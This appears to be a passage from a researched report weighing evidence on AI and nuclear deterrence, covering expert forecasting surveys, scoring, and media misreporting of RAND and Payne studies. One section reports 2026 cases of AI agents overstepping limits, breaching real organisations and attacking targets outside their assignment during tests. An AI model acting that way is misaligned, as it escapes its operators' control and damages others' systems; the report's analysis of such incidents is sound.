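The war between the United States and Iran shows how far AI has entered conventional warfare. According to AI Frontiers, American and Israeli forces used it to analyse their own forces and potential targets, and the United States struck more than 10,000 targets in the first four weeks. American forces also seem to have used language models; Jensen and colleagues cite a *Washington Post* report from March whose headline called Anthropic's Claude "central" to the campaign.

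Ten thousand targets in 28 days is about one every four minutes. Five officers working at any given time could keep up while spending 20 minutes checking each target, so the pace alone does not rule out human judgment. The total does not show how carefully anyone checked, so a serious assessment would need records of how often officers rejected the software's suggestions.

The war provides somewhat better evidence about finding hidden missiles. AI Frontiers describes Iranians trying to fire hidden missiles and drones before American drones found and destroyed them. Even with AI and aircraft overhead, the United States evidently did not find everything at the start. That counts against the idea that AI already makes a disarming strike easy, since such a strike has to destroy nearly every weapon before the enemy can use it. But Iran has no nuclear weapons, and the United States may not have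 been attempting such a strike. Without figures on how many launchers survived, it is hard to say how close the attackers came.

Nuclear-armed governments may also have noticed that, as Yuan writes, the American and Israeli strikes devastated Iran's top leadership within hours. A leader who expects a similar attack has more reason to authorise others in advance to launch nuclear weapons, or to want a system like Perimeter. No government has publicly drawn that conclusion, and conventional bombing could produce the same fear without AI.

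AI Frontiers notes that nobody has linked the decision to go to war to advice from an AI. This slightly eases the worry that AI advisers will push leaders towards escalation, but it is evidence from only one war, and the American government might not publish such advice.

### AI agents that went beyond their instructions

In 2026, AI companies disclosed several cases in which AI agents (language models that can use tools and carry out long tasks) did things their operators had not authorised. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills.

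The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency. In September, The Next Web described British government tests of an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. With its cyber safeguards switched off, the model sometimes attacked targets outside its assignment, though only in simulation.

These incidents are more informative than a simulated nuclear crisis in one respect, because some of the agents damaged real computer systems. They show that operators can wrongly believe they have isolated a model, and that a model can pursue a task by means nobody approved. A military should take both lessons seriously before connecting an agent to anything important.

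What is missing is any evidence that a nuclear-armed state has put such an agent where it could affect NC3. For an incident like these to endanger deterrence, several further things would have to happen:

1. A military installs an agent on a network that connects, directly or indirectly, to nuclear warning or command.
2. The agent has permission to change data or send messages, or finds a way to do so.
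3. Its false data or messages get past independent sensors and the people who compare them.
4. A leader acts on the false information, or the agent defeats the separate safeguards on launch orders.

The 2026 incidents are relevant mainly to the second step, and only by analogy. A program that can only read satellite images and write summaries might mislead an analyst, but it has far fewer ways to interfere with other systems than an agent with hacking tools. The British tests are also no guide to how often an agent would misbehave in military service, where the instructions, tools and safeguards would differ.

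The incidents fit Shanahan's concern that errors could spread from ordinary intelligence software better than the fear that a machine could launch missiles. Horowitz describes distrust after early accidents, so public failures may also make generals slower to adopt agents. A contract or safety audit showing that an agent could write to a warning network would be the first evidence linking these incidents to nuclear systems, but nobody has published one.

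## Expert surveys and probability forecasts

Because the evidence is indirect, researchers ask experts to weigh it and estimate the probability that AI will destabilise nuclear deterrence. These estimates are easier to compare and check than warnings, but they are still limited by what the experts know.

### From an opinion to a number

*Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) argues for expressing probabilities as numbers because words are easily misread. Its example is the American-backed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs in 1961. The Joint Chiefs of Staff put the chance of success at 30% but told President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance", which he reportedly took to mean that the odds were good. The paper also cites a 2018 survey in which people interpreted "a real possibility" as anything from 20% to 80%.

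In a forecasting survey, a researcher defines an event and a deadline, asks each participant for a probability, and combines the answers, usually by taking the median (the middle answer). After the deadline, the researcher can score each forecast. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who said 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. Forecasters can expect their best average score when they state the probability they actually believe, so the scoring discourages exaggeration.

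A single score mostly reflects luck, but over hundreds of forecasts a researcher can also check the forecaster's calibration. This works less well for rare events. If an event has a 1% chance and a forecaster says 0.2%, the error worsens the score by only 0.000064 points on average, so detecting it would take an enormous number of questions. That fivefold difference matters a great deal in a forecast of nuclear war.

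### The largest survey of nuclear specialists

Williams and colleagues ran their survey in 2024 for the Forecasting Research Institute and the Open Nuclear Network. They recruited 110 nuclear specialists and 41 "superforecasters", people who had outperformed experts and intelligence analysts in earlier forecasting tournaments. The specialists needed either five years of relevant experience or two years and a relevant graduate degree. The median participant spent nine hours on two questionnaires, one about possible causes of nuclear war and one about policies.

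The main question was how likely it was that, by 2045, nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period. The median estimate was 5% among specialists, 1% among superforecasters and 10% in a sample of 401 members of the American public. People with high estimates pointed to conflicts between nuclear powers, new military technology and the decline of arms control. Those with low estimates pointed to the absence of nuclear use since 1945 and the way fear of retaliation restrains leaders. Some also thought that so many deaths would require an exchange aimed at major cities.

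The specialists' estimates varied widely around the 5% median. A quarter said 1% or less, and another quarter said 18.5% or more. These figures imply a mean of at least 6%, so a reporter who used the mean would have published a higher number.

Williams and colleagues also list earlier surveys, including one that the psychologist Philip Tetlock ran in 1997, the Lugar Survey of 2005 and a 2022 tournament on catastrophic risks. The table's last column spreads each median evenly over the years it covers.

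| Survey | Event | Median | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetlock, 1997: 11 nuclear experts | Nuclear weapons used in combat by 2047 | 29% | 0.7% |
| Lugar, 2005: 79 security experts | A nuclear attack within ten years | 20% | 2.2% |
| Tournament, 2022: 12 experts | Nuclear weapons kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2050 | 3.4% | 0.12% |
| Tournament, 2022: 88 superforecasters | The same | 1.8% | 0.06% |
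| Williams and colleagues, 2024: 110 experts | More than 10 million deaths by 2045 | 5% | 0.24% |
| Williams and colleagues, 2024: 41 superforecasters | The same | 1% | 0.05% |

Much of the variation comes from differing definitions, since a single nuclear attack is far more likely than the death of a tenth of humanity. But the superforecasters' answers are also inconsistent. They gave roughly 800 million deaths a higher yearly chance in 2022 than they gave 10 million deaths in 2024, although 10 million deaths must be at least as likely. The two groups were not identical, and opinions may have changed after the first year of the war in Ukraine. Still, it would be unwise to give much weight to a difference between 1% and 2%.

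Specialists may also overrate the danger they study. Participants in the 2024 survey chose a region to answer questions about. Those who chose the Korean Peninsula gave it a median 28% chance of being the main cause of any catastrophe, compared with 20% among the other experts. Williams and colleagues found no statistically significant difference for the other three regions.

### The nearest thing to a question about AI

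Williams and colleagues asked about a policy under which the United States, Russia, China, France and Britain would jointly develop a way to assess the risks of AI in NC3, and would suspend the use of high-risk models there. The median expert thought this would reduce the risk of catastrophe by 20%, and the median superforecaster by 7%. About a fifth of the experts expected no effect, and nobody expected the policy to make things worse. Williams and colleagues did not ask how much AI adds to the risk.

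The answers don't establish what share of nuclear risk experts attribute to AI. It could be less than a fifth, because five rival governments that worked together on such a framework might come to trust each other more, which would reduce the risk from other causes. It could also be more than a fifth, because the policy leaves out India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea, and would not stop anybody from using AI to hunt submarines or speed up a conventional war.

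Two other questions are relevant to the five claims about AI, though neither mentions it. One was about an inadvertent detonation, in which a state wrongly concludes that it is under attack and launches. The median expert gave this a 1.3% chance by 2030 and the median superforecaster 0.1%. These forecasts cover wars started by any kind of false alarm, whether it came from an AI system or a faulty chip.

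The other question was about missile submarines becoming more detectable. The median participant would not change their forecast of catastrophe if this happened. This is modest evidence against the claim that exposed submarines are a major route to war. However, a submarine can become more detectable and still be very hard to find, so participants may not have been imagining the situation that worries pessimists.

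### A newer survey, and the missing question

Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues asked much more directly about AI in *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026). They surveyed 111 American specialists for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, between April and July 2026. Most of the respondents (87%) had worked for the US government. Just over half (54%) thought AI would increase the risk of escalation between the United States and China, and 7% thought it would reduce it.

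Only 42 people answered the section on nuclear weapons. Half of them thought the risks of putting current or near-term AI into NC3 outweighed the benefits, while 21% viewed it positively. When they ranked the dangers, 62% put mistaken AI warnings or recommendations in their top three, and 62% included automation bias under time pressure. In written comments, respondents feared accidental war more than a deliberate attack. Some were particularly concerned that weaker states might build automatic retaliation systems.

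These percentages count people and do not measure the size of the danger. The 54% figure would be the same whether those respondents all expected a tiny increase in risk or a tenfold one. The 76% of the nuclear group who expected AI to affect deterrence or strategic stability also includes people who expect it to help.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues recruited participants through professional networks, and they acknowledge that their sample probably overrepresents people who consider AI an important issue. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, supported the survey and was also a partner in the Federation of American Scientists roundtable, so the survey and roundtable are not entirely independent evidence of expert opinion.

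The survey also asked how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people before 2050. Most respondents gave a chance below 10%, and 26% gave 10% or more. Williams and colleagues used almost the same death toll for nuclear catastrophe, but AI might kill that many people through an engineered disease, and a nuclear war might have nothing to do with AI. If somebody gives a 5% chance to a nuclear catastrophe and a 3% chance to an AI-caused one, the chance of an AI-caused nuclear catastrophe could be anything from zero to 3%.

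Neither survey included a question about that overlap, and no other published survey seems to isolate AI's contribution to the risk of nuclear war. Any number for AI's effect that is attributed to "experts" therefore probably comes from a question about something else.

Other expert studies have different aims. NTI's *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies* used interviews with 32 experts to identify risks and opportunities. Such interviews are a good way to find dangers that nobody has listed, but they do not show how likely those dangers are. A 2025 Carnegie Endowment pilot study compared skilled forecasters with specialists on nuclear use and escalation in general.

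Some people fill the gap with a guess. *AI takeoff and nuclear war*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that, on a very broad view, AI might be as likely to cut the risk tenfold as to raise it tenfold. Those odds would increase the expected risk. If the yearly risk is 0.1%, equal chances of 0.01% and 1% average about 0.5%, five times the original risk. With equal chances of halving and doubling, the average would rise by only a quarter. So not knowing whether AI will raise or lower the risk doesn't justify assuming that it makes no difference on average, but the size of the expected increase depends entirely on the guess.

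Summaries can also misreport survey results. Respondents to the 2026 survey gave a median probability of 33% that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. The summary on the web page for the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* reports this as 33% of people expecting it to happen. If a third of respondents were nearly certain and the rest dismissed the idea, 33% would expect it to happen, but the median probability would be close to zero.

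### How good forecasters have been

Tetlock, who co-wrote the 2024 nuclear survey, did the best-known work on whether political experts can predict events. From the 1980s to the early 2000s, he collected tens of thousands of forecasts from 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he reported that the experts did only slightly better than chance on average, and worse than simple rules such as assuming that recent trends would continue. They were overconfident and tended to predict too much change. Experts who relied on one big idea did worse than those who drew on many.

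This is a reason to suspect that the specialists' 5% is too high, since a nuclear catastrophe would be a very large change. The superforecasters' better record also gives some support to their lower estimate. But Williams and colleagues acknowledge that most evidence of lasting forecasting skill comes from questions about events only one to six months ahead, while their own main question has a 21-year horizon. Specialists also sometimes do better than generalists. When Tetlock and colleagues scored long-range forecasts from 1988 and 1997, the specialists had predicted the spread of nuclear weapons more accurately, though not changes to national borders.

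On AI, experts have erred in the opposite direction, by expecting too little progress. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute said that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. In its 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to AI advances that then occurred, and AI specialists gave 24.6%, according to a machine-written summary in Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*. If those figures are right, both groups underestimated progress, and the superforecasters, who have the best record at forecasting politics, were further off.

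A forecast about AI and nuclear war requires judging both the chance of war and the pace of AI progress. Someone who overestimates the chance of war and underestimates AI might be roughly right by luck, but there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out. It is also unclear whether faster AI progress should raise or lower the estimate. Militaries might get reliable warning software sooner, or they might buy unreliable software sooner because the technology looks impressive. The record therefore justifies widening the range more than moving the estimate up or down.

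### Why waiting will not settle it

Researchers cannot score most nuclear forecasts by waiting, because peace is the likely outcome whether the forecaster is right or wrong. Suppose one person thinks the yearly risk of nuclear war is 0.2% and another thinks it is 1%. A peaceful year has a probability of 0.998 on the first view and 0.99 on the second, so it favours the lower estimate by a ratio of 0.998 to 0.99, or about 1.008. The years multiply. To favour the lower estimate by ten to one, peace would have to last for n years, where

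(0.998 / 0.99)^n = 10.

This gives n = ln 10 / ln(0.998 / 0.99), or about 286 years, and even that assumes a constant risk.

It is even harder to tell whether the specialists or the superforecasters of 2024 were more accurate, because both groups' yearly probabilities are so small. If the world reaches 2045 without a catastrophe, the evidence will favour the superforecasters' 1% over the specialists' 5% by only 0.99 to 0.95, or 1.04 to one. It would take nearly 1,200 years without a catastrophe to favour the superforecasters by ten to one. A catastrophe by 2045 would favour the specialists by five to one.

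The same reasoning limits what anyone can learn from old forecasts. The median expert in the Lugar Survey put the chance of a nuclear attack within ten years at 20%, and none occurred. This hardly counts against the forecast, which implied an 80% chance of no attack. Detecting AI's effect this way would be harder still, because AI accounts for only part of a total risk that nobody can measure.

Williams and colleagues partly avoided the problem by asking participants to predict the median expert's answer. Researchers can score these predictions immediately, and there is some evidence that the method can produce forecasts as accurate as those from people who expect to be scored on real outcomes. Its weakness for nuclear war is that if the experts all share a mistake, the participant who predicts their answers best will repeat it.

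### What the Doomsday Clock measures

The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* has published the Doomsday Clock since 1947 to show how close it thinks humanity is to destroying itself. In January 2026 it moved the Clock from 89 to 85 seconds to midnight, the closest ever, and gave AI as one of its reasons.

The Doomsday Clock's setting is a judgement rather than a probability, which would need a defined event and period. The *Bulletin* has not published a rule for converting seconds into either, so a four-second move could mean that the risk had doubled or barely changed. Nobody can give the Clock a Brier score, because it makes no predictions with deadlines. It also combines nuclear weapons with climate change, biological threats and AI, so a reader cannot work out how much of the movement came from AI, let alone from AI's effect on deterrence.

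The Clock gives strange results if read as a literal measure of risk. It stood at seven minutes to midnight in October 1962, and the *Bulletin* did not move it during the Cuban missile crisis. On that reading, the world was about five times further from disaster then than it is now.

The *Bulletin* can reasonably reply that it means the Clock to get people's attention, and that it publishes its reasons for each setting, which readers can check one by one. The setting itself adds little to those reasons, so someone who has already counted them as evidence should not count the Clock again.

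### Questions that would be more useful

A better survey would ask participants for two estimates of the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2045. The first would assume that governments adopt AI in warning and advice as widely as participants expect. The second would assume that governments keep that use at its 2026 level and everything else stays the same. Someone who answered 3% and 2.5% would be attributing half a percentage point, or a sixth of the total, to further adoption. Researchers could ask the same pair of questions about AI that finds submarines and about faster conventional war.

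The words "everything else stays the same" are essential. A government may adopt risky AI because relations with its rival are already bad, so learning that it had done so could raise someone's estimate of the risk even if the software were harmless. Williams and colleagues accounted for this in their questions about policies by telling participants to count only what a policy would cause and to ignore what its adoption would reveal about the world.

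Conditional questions are also closer to what leaders need. The Carnegie pilot study quotes an account of the Cuban missile crisis in which hawks favoured whatever was most likely to get the Soviet missiles out, while doves favoured whatever carried the least risk of nuclear war. To choose, both groups needed the probability of each outcome under each option, and a single probability of war would not have helped them.

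Short-term indicators would show much sooner who was right. Researchers could ask whether, by the end of 2028, an official inquiry will blame AI for a false alarm that reached a country's senior commanders. Suppose pessimists give this a 30% chance and sceptics 5%. If it happens, the evidence favours the pessimists by six to one, and if it does not, the evidence favours the sceptics by 0.95 to 0.70, or about 1.4 to one. If eight independent events with the same forecasts all failed to occur, the evidence would favour the sceptics by more than ten to one within a few years instead of 286.

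The indicators would have to be events that outsiders can observe, which rules out many of the best ones. The remaining indicators would test only predictions about the early steps towards war, so pessimists could correctly predict every false alarm and still be wrong about whether leaders would launch.

Forecasters should also give their reasons and date them. In September 2025, Shanahan saw no evidence of plans to put AI directly into NC3. A year later, in a foreword to the survey by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, he and Philip Reiner described AI as being integrated into the "sensing, warning, and decision-support layers" of nuclear command and control. He may have seen new evidence, or he may not count those layers as "directly" part of NC3. If he had given a probability and a reason both times, readers could tell whether he had changed his mind.

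## How to judge a think tank, a commentator or a headline

Most people meet claims about AI and nuclear war in a news story or a think tank's report, usually with no probability or deadline that would let anyone score them later. They have to decide how far to trust the writer, often without the knowledge to check the argument. The philosopher Alvin Goldman worked on this problem in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001). He described five kinds of evidence that a layperson can use when experts disagree:

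1. the arguments each expert gives, including replies to the other side
2. whether other experts agree
3. credentials, and what people who can judge expertise think of the expert
4. the expert's interests and biases
5. the expert's track record

These tests work less well here than in medicine, where many doctors know the whole subject and can see whether patients recover. Few people know both AI and nuclear operations, and governments keep much of the relevant evidence secret. A reader also has to find out what the expert claimed before testing it, because claims often change between a study and a headline, as happened with two of the best-known studies in this field.

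### A planning date that became a forecast

Geist and Lohn included many caveats in their 2018 RAND paper. They wrote that workshop participants, who were looking ahead to 2040, "appeared to agree" that advanced AI "could severely compromise" strategic stability. The paper also describes possible benefits.

RAND's press release, *By 2040, artificial intelligence could upend nuclear stability* (2018), kept most of these conditions. It described AI-controlled doomsday machines as unlikely and mentioned the possible benefits. However, it gave the paper's title as "Will Artificial Intelligence Increase the Risk of Nuclear War?" The real title is "How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?", which allows for the possibility that AI could reduce the risk.

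Journalists changed RAND's message more. A Fox News story published the same day, *Doomsday AI machines could lead to nuclear war, think tank paper warns* (Miles, 2018), featured in its headline the machines that RAND thought unlikely. City AM's *AI could cause a nuclear war by 2040* said the war could come "as early as 2040", making the end of RAND's planning period the earliest date for the danger. Browne's *AI could lead to a nuclear war by 2040, US think-tank warns*, for CNBC, was similar. Gizmodo's *AI Could Dramatically Increase Risk of Nuclear War by 2040* added "Dramatically", although Geist and Lohn had not estimated the size of any increase. Army Technology said RAND argued that AI "fundamentally removes" mutual assured destruction, the condition in which any all-out attack would bring a devastating reply. RAND's release said only that AI had the potential to erode it.

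Of these writers, only the one at Army Technology dropped the "could" from RAND's main claim. But "could" conveys very little, since almost anything could happen. Leaving out RAND's conditions was more serious, because the danger RAND described depended on how governments would respond when frightened. The headlines also changed the outcome from weaker deterrence to nuclear war.

The researchers were partly to blame. City AM quoted Lohn as saying "This isn't just a movie scenario", and remarks like that lead to such headlines.

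### Twenty games out of 21

*AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne's study of simulated crises, was easy to misreport because it used the same figure, 95%, for games with mutual nuclear signalling and for games with tactical nuclear use.

King's College London used the 95% figure for signalling. Computer Weekly's *AI chooses nuclear escalation in 95% of simulated crises* used it first for nuclear strikes and soon afterwards for signalling. Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* fairly described what happened in the games, but readers could easily take it to mean the models almost always chose a strike.

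Other versions strayed further from the study. OECD's *AI Models Consistently Escalate to Nuclear War in Simulated Military Scenarios* (2026), an entry with an AI-generated summary, credited the work to King's "and other institutions", although Payne was the only author. Its title could also be read as meaning all-out war, which a model deliberately chose only once.

Slashdot's headline, *AIs Can't Stop Recommending Nuclear Strikes*, repeated one from *New Scientist*. The models were playing leaders, so they were not recommending anything. The *New York Post* called the models more willing than humans to start a nuclear war, although no humans played.

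Futurism also dropped a qualification from an outside expert's comment. Tong Zhao, a nuclear policy specialist, told *New Scientist* that AI models "may not understand 'stakes' as humans perceive them". Futurism reported him as saying that the models were "unable to" understand them.

The most common error was to mistake what had been counted. Payne's 95% was a share of games, and the share of moves was far smaller. Similarly, a foul in 95% of football matches would not mean that players commit fouls 95% of the time. A reader who sees a percentage should therefore ask what it is a percentage of, and whether anyone measured the comparison group.

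Reading past the headline also helps. Both Futurism and Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) quoted Payne as saying that nobody is handing machines the keys to missile silos. He was more worried about models that advise human strategists.

### Ten reports from one source

Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he tells them. If they would repeat his claim whether or not it was true, their agreement adds no evidence beyond his own word.

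Suppose a reader gives a claim a 5% chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 19, and each report of it is twice as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. Ten independent reports double the odds ten times, to 1,024 to 19, which is a probability of about 98%. But if all ten reporters relied on one source and would have repeated it in any case, the odds double only once, to 2 to 19, and the probability is still under 10%.

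| Independent sources behind the ten reports | Probability that the claim is true |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5% |
| 2 | 17% |
| 3 | 30% |
| 5 | 63% |
| 10 | 98% |

Reporters usually do some checking. Suppose nine of them follow an original source, and each would repeat the claim 90% of the time if it were true and 80% of the time if it were false. Each report then multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 0.9/0.8, or 1.125. If the reporters check independently, their nine reports and the original source together raise the probability to about 23%.

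The easiest way to spot a shared source is to look for repeated wording. Lohn's remark that "some experts fear" new types of catastrophic mistakes appeared in RAND's release and in the articles by Fox News, City AM and Army Technology. Geist's line about "itchier trigger fingers" appeared in the Fox News article and in a feature from the World Economic Forum (2018). Two websites, Future Timeline (2018) and domain-b (2018), published RAND's release almost word for word under its original title. Someone who read the coverage in all eight outlets would have had roughly as much evidence as one paper provides.

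The same thing happened in 2026. An online critique, *Did Kenneth Payne's nuclear AI study fuel a credibility crisis for Anthropic?*, lists nine outlets that had covered Payne's study by 27 February, three of which published the same Futurism article.

Experts can influence one another's opinions too. RAND's participants discussed the question together first, so their apparent agreement is weaker evidence than the same number of matching private opinions. It helps to look for agreement from someone who had different information or a reason to disagree. Leo Keay, whose research builds on the King's work, wrote for RUSI that the King's results offer "limited insights into real-world escalation dynamics". Keay was promoting his own, more realistic scenarios, but his criticism still counts for more than a complaint from somebody who dislikes all such research.

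### Arguments a layperson can check

Goldman accepts that a layperson often cannot tell whether an expert's premises are true. But a layperson may be able to see which expert answers the other's objections, and can treat this as indirect evidence of who knows more. Goldman warns that quick and smooth replies may show only skill at debating.

Some checks require no technical knowledge. Careful writers name the task AI would perform, such as sorting radar data or advising a president, and compare the AI with whatever does the job now. They also describe an observation that would count against their claim. Horowitz does well on this test because he raises the best objection to his own argument and makes a prediction that evidence could refute. The Nobel laureates' declaration does badly because it gives no example. It may still be true, but it gives a reader who was unsure no new reason to believe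 it.

Payne did well to publish his code and full results, which is largely why critics could find the faults in his study. It would be a mistake to trust him less than a commentator who discloses nothing.

Officials sometimes say that secret evidence supports them. Suppose they would say this 90% of the time if they had such evidence and 60% of the time if they had nothing convincing. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, so the statement would raise a 30% probability that they have the evidence to about 39%. A vague appeal to secrets therefore deserves some weight, but much less than evidence that outsiders can examine. It also deserves less than a statement that could embarrass the official if wrong, such as a date by which a system will be in service.

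### Credentials in two fields

RAND's second workshop in 2017 brought AI and nuclear specialists together, but only three of the 19 participants described themselves as working in both AI and national security. Seven chose AI, five chose national security and four chose neither.

Geist and Lohn report that groups at that workshop disagreed about whether AI could find a country's hidden missiles. The group dominated by nuclear specialists concluded that it could. Another group, which included a prominent expert on software that generates realistic fakes, thought the defender could fool the AI. The people who knew less about AI had more confidence in it. One afternoon's discussion proves little, but it shows how an expert in one field can accept claims about the other too readily.

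A reader can divide the question by field of expertise. An oceanographer can say how far sound from a submarine travels, a machine-learning researcher can say how easily software mistakes a decoy for a launcher, and a former warning officer can describe what the staff do when two sensors disagree. None of them has special knowledge of how a frightened president would behave. A Nobel Prize in chemistry or medicine is good evidence of intelligence, but it does not make the winner an expert in any of these subjects.

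Former officials know things that academics do not, but their knowledge goes out of date. Someone who left the Pentagon in 2020 may understand launch procedures very well but know nothing about the language models its staff began using later. Secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a former official saw the relevant programme or only worked nearby.

### Who pays for the research

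In *No Such Thing as a Free Donation?* (*International Relations*, 2022), Kjølv Egeland and Benoît Pelopidas studied the funding of nuclear policy research. They examined who gives money to leading foreign-policy think tanks, and interviewed grant managers and current and former think tank staff. They found that donors with a stake in nuclear weapons, including governments and arms makers, were common. They also found that this money restricted intellectual freedom, partly because analysts avoided conclusions that might upset a donor.

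A think tank could reply that donors choose analysts who already agree with them, so the money need not change anybody's mind. It could also argue that people with complaints may be more willing to give interviews, and that analysts may be freer with several donors who have opposing interests than with one. These objections are reasonable, but if donors support only the analysts who agree with them, the public hears a distorted range of opinion even when everyone is sincere.

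Suppose, for example, that AI is harmless to deterrence, but 20% of studies would find a danger by chance. A donor pays for 50 honest studies and publicises only the alarming ones. Readers see ten warnings and never hear of the other 40 studies. A donor that wanted reassurance could publicise only those 40 instead.

Every major group of funders has interests that could affect this debate:

- Governments may exaggerate a rival's progress to justify spending, and play down the faults in their own systems.
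- Arms makers profit from new warning software and from the sensors and missiles that a frightened government might buy. They also lose if customers decide that AI is too unreliable.
- AI companies can benefit from warnings that make their products sound powerful or that lead to rules smaller rivals cannot afford. When they want military contracts, they have a reason to sound reassuring.
- Donors concerned about catastrophic risk tend to support people who already consider AI dangerous. Researchers who conclude that the danger is small may find it harder to get their next grant.

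Researchers who study conflicts of interest can have them too. Pelopidas founded a research programme that refuses money from both the nuclear weapons business and anti-nuclear activists. This makes his work more independent, but also gives him a reason to find that other people's funding is a problem.

RAND paid for its 2018 paper with gifts from supporters and its own operating income, according to the release. That is better than a contract from a company selling warning software, but a reader can't tell from this who the supporters were or what they wanted.

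A source's interests are a reason to check its claims more carefully, but they do not refute them, and guesses about motive are often worthless. The online critic of Payne's study points out that King's promoted it during a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic over limits on military use of Claude. The critic wonders whether the study damaged Anthropic's credibility, but also quotes a blog's description of it as a perfectly timed gift to the company. The timing fits both motives, so it is not evidence for either. The critic also objects that Payne did not disclose any funding, but estimates that running the models cost less than $30, so the study may have needed little funding.

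Several of the critique's other points are good, including the lack of human players and independent review. But a critic's figures need checking as much as the study's, and this critic miscounts the games. According to the critique, the evidence that GPT-5.2 changes its behaviour under deadlines comes from three games without a deadline and four with one. Payne's results list four without and eight with.

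### Failed warnings and failed reassurances

Some claims that only an expert can assess today become easy for anyone to check later. Goldman's example is a predicted eclipse. Someone who cannot follow the astronomer's calculations can still look at the sky on the predicted day. Nuclear forecasts can seldom be checked so clearly, but a few have come close.

In the late 1950s, American politicians, journalists and Air Force officers warned of a "missile gap", saying that the Soviet Union was pulling far ahead in intercontinental missiles. In September 1961, American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union had only 10 to 25 launchers, and the United States was in the lead. Many of those who gave the warning stood to gain from it, because the Air Force wanted more missiles and the Democrats wanted to win the 1960 election. AI Frontiers argues that the false warning contributed to the Cuban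 missile crisis.

In March 1963, President John F. Kennedy, who had campaigned on the missile gap, said he was haunted by the feeling that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. There were no more than seven in 1975, even counting Israel. Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist, wrote in his 2004 book *Nuclear Terrorism* that a nuclear terrorist attack on the United States in the following decade was more likely than not, but none occurred.

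Kennedy's warning included "unless we are successful", words people often leave out when they cite it as a failed prediction. Governments then negotiated the non-proliferation treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, and the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan to abandon their weapons programmes in the 1970s. His warning may have helped to prevent what he feared, although some of the countries that people expected to build a bomb might never have done so anyway.

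Allison also attached a condition, "on the current path". Governments did more to secure nuclear material after 2004, and leaders held summits on it from 2010. But American programmes to secure Soviet material had begun in the early 1990s, so they were already part of the path he described. That makes it harder to credit his warning with changing the outcome, though nobody can rule it out.

A single miss is also weak evidence against a forecaster. If Allison's probability was 51%, he gave a 49% chance to what happened, while a sceptic who said 5% gave it 95%. The outcome favours the sceptic by about two to one, which is too little to justify ignoring everything else Allison wrote.

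Confident reassurances have failed as well. On 20 September 1949, three weeks after the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb, American intelligence analysts judged that it would most probably have one in mid-1953. On 19 September 1962, when Soviet nuclear missiles were already arriving in Cuba, the American intelligence agencies concluded that Moscow was unlikely to base them there because this would be so unlike its past behaviour. John McCone, the head of the CIA, had suspected that Moscow would do so. His analysts shared an assumption about what Soviet leaders considered sensible, so their agreement was weaker evidence than it appeared.

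These are famous cases, so they can't show whether warnings or reassurances fail more often. They suggest that a calm tone deserves no more automatic trust than an alarmed one. People who warn about AI could make their record easier to judge by naming in advance the measure that would prevent the disaster. The warning might deserve some credit if governments adopted the measure and nothing happened, but it would look weaker if they ignored it and nothing happened for a long time.

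### The same tests for a sceptic

In June 2026, AI Frontiers published *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, a commentary that calls most research on AI and nuclear launch decisions a distraction. Its main point, that leaders would not hand launch decisions to AI, is reasonable, but some of its evidence is as weak as the evidence for the alarm it criticises.

The commentary accepts the press version of Payne's result and calls the *New York Post*'s comparison with humans accurate. It also lists ten funders of research on AI and nuclear weapons, including the Defense Department, Anthropic and the Future of Life Institute. The list doesn't show that money explains the alarm, because the funders want different things and the commentary gives no example of one changing a conclusion.

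The commentary claims that voters would punish a leader who trusted AI with nuclear war. Its evidence is a finding about trust in AI generally, that only 3% of Americans think people should trust information from AI almost all of the time. Voters might never learn that software was sorting early-warning data, and might not object if they did.

The commentary also argues that militaries don't need AI for nuclear war because their targets are large and chosen in advance. It compares nuclear war to setting fire to a haystack, and conventional war to finding a moving needle. The argument holds for cities and missile silos, but not for mobile launchers and submarines, which move and are hard to find.

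The commentary then makes alarming claims of its own. It describes the AI arms race as more intense than earlier ones but gives no measure of intensity, such as government spending as a share of national income. Much of its evidence is statements by leaders, including Vladimir Putin's 2017 remark that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. Leaders say such things partly to justify spending, so the statements show that governments want to win but are poor evidence of how insecure they feel.

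The commentary also argues that governments see AI as winner-takes-all. China has deterred the United States with about 600 warheads against 3,700, or 16% as many, but the commentary says no leader would accept 16% of a rival's AI capability. Nobody has a way to measure 16% of a rival's AI capability. The commentary's example of DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose R1 model surprised Americans, suggests that a country that is behind can catch up. Governments may still fear falling behind permanently, but this example does not show that the fear is justified.

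The claim that hypersonic gliders leave leaders less time to respond needs the most scrutiny, because the commentary recommends making their regulation a priority. There are doubts about how much warning the gliders remove, and short warning times are much older than these weapons. During the Cold War, a missile from a submarine close to the coast could already arrive in about ten minutes. The commentary lists quantum navigation among the AI-enabled technologies in these gliders, although quantum navigation is still largely experimental. Russia put its Avangard glider into service in 2019, before the recent advances in language models. Limits on gliders might be worthwhile, but the commentary does not show how much of the danger comes from AI.

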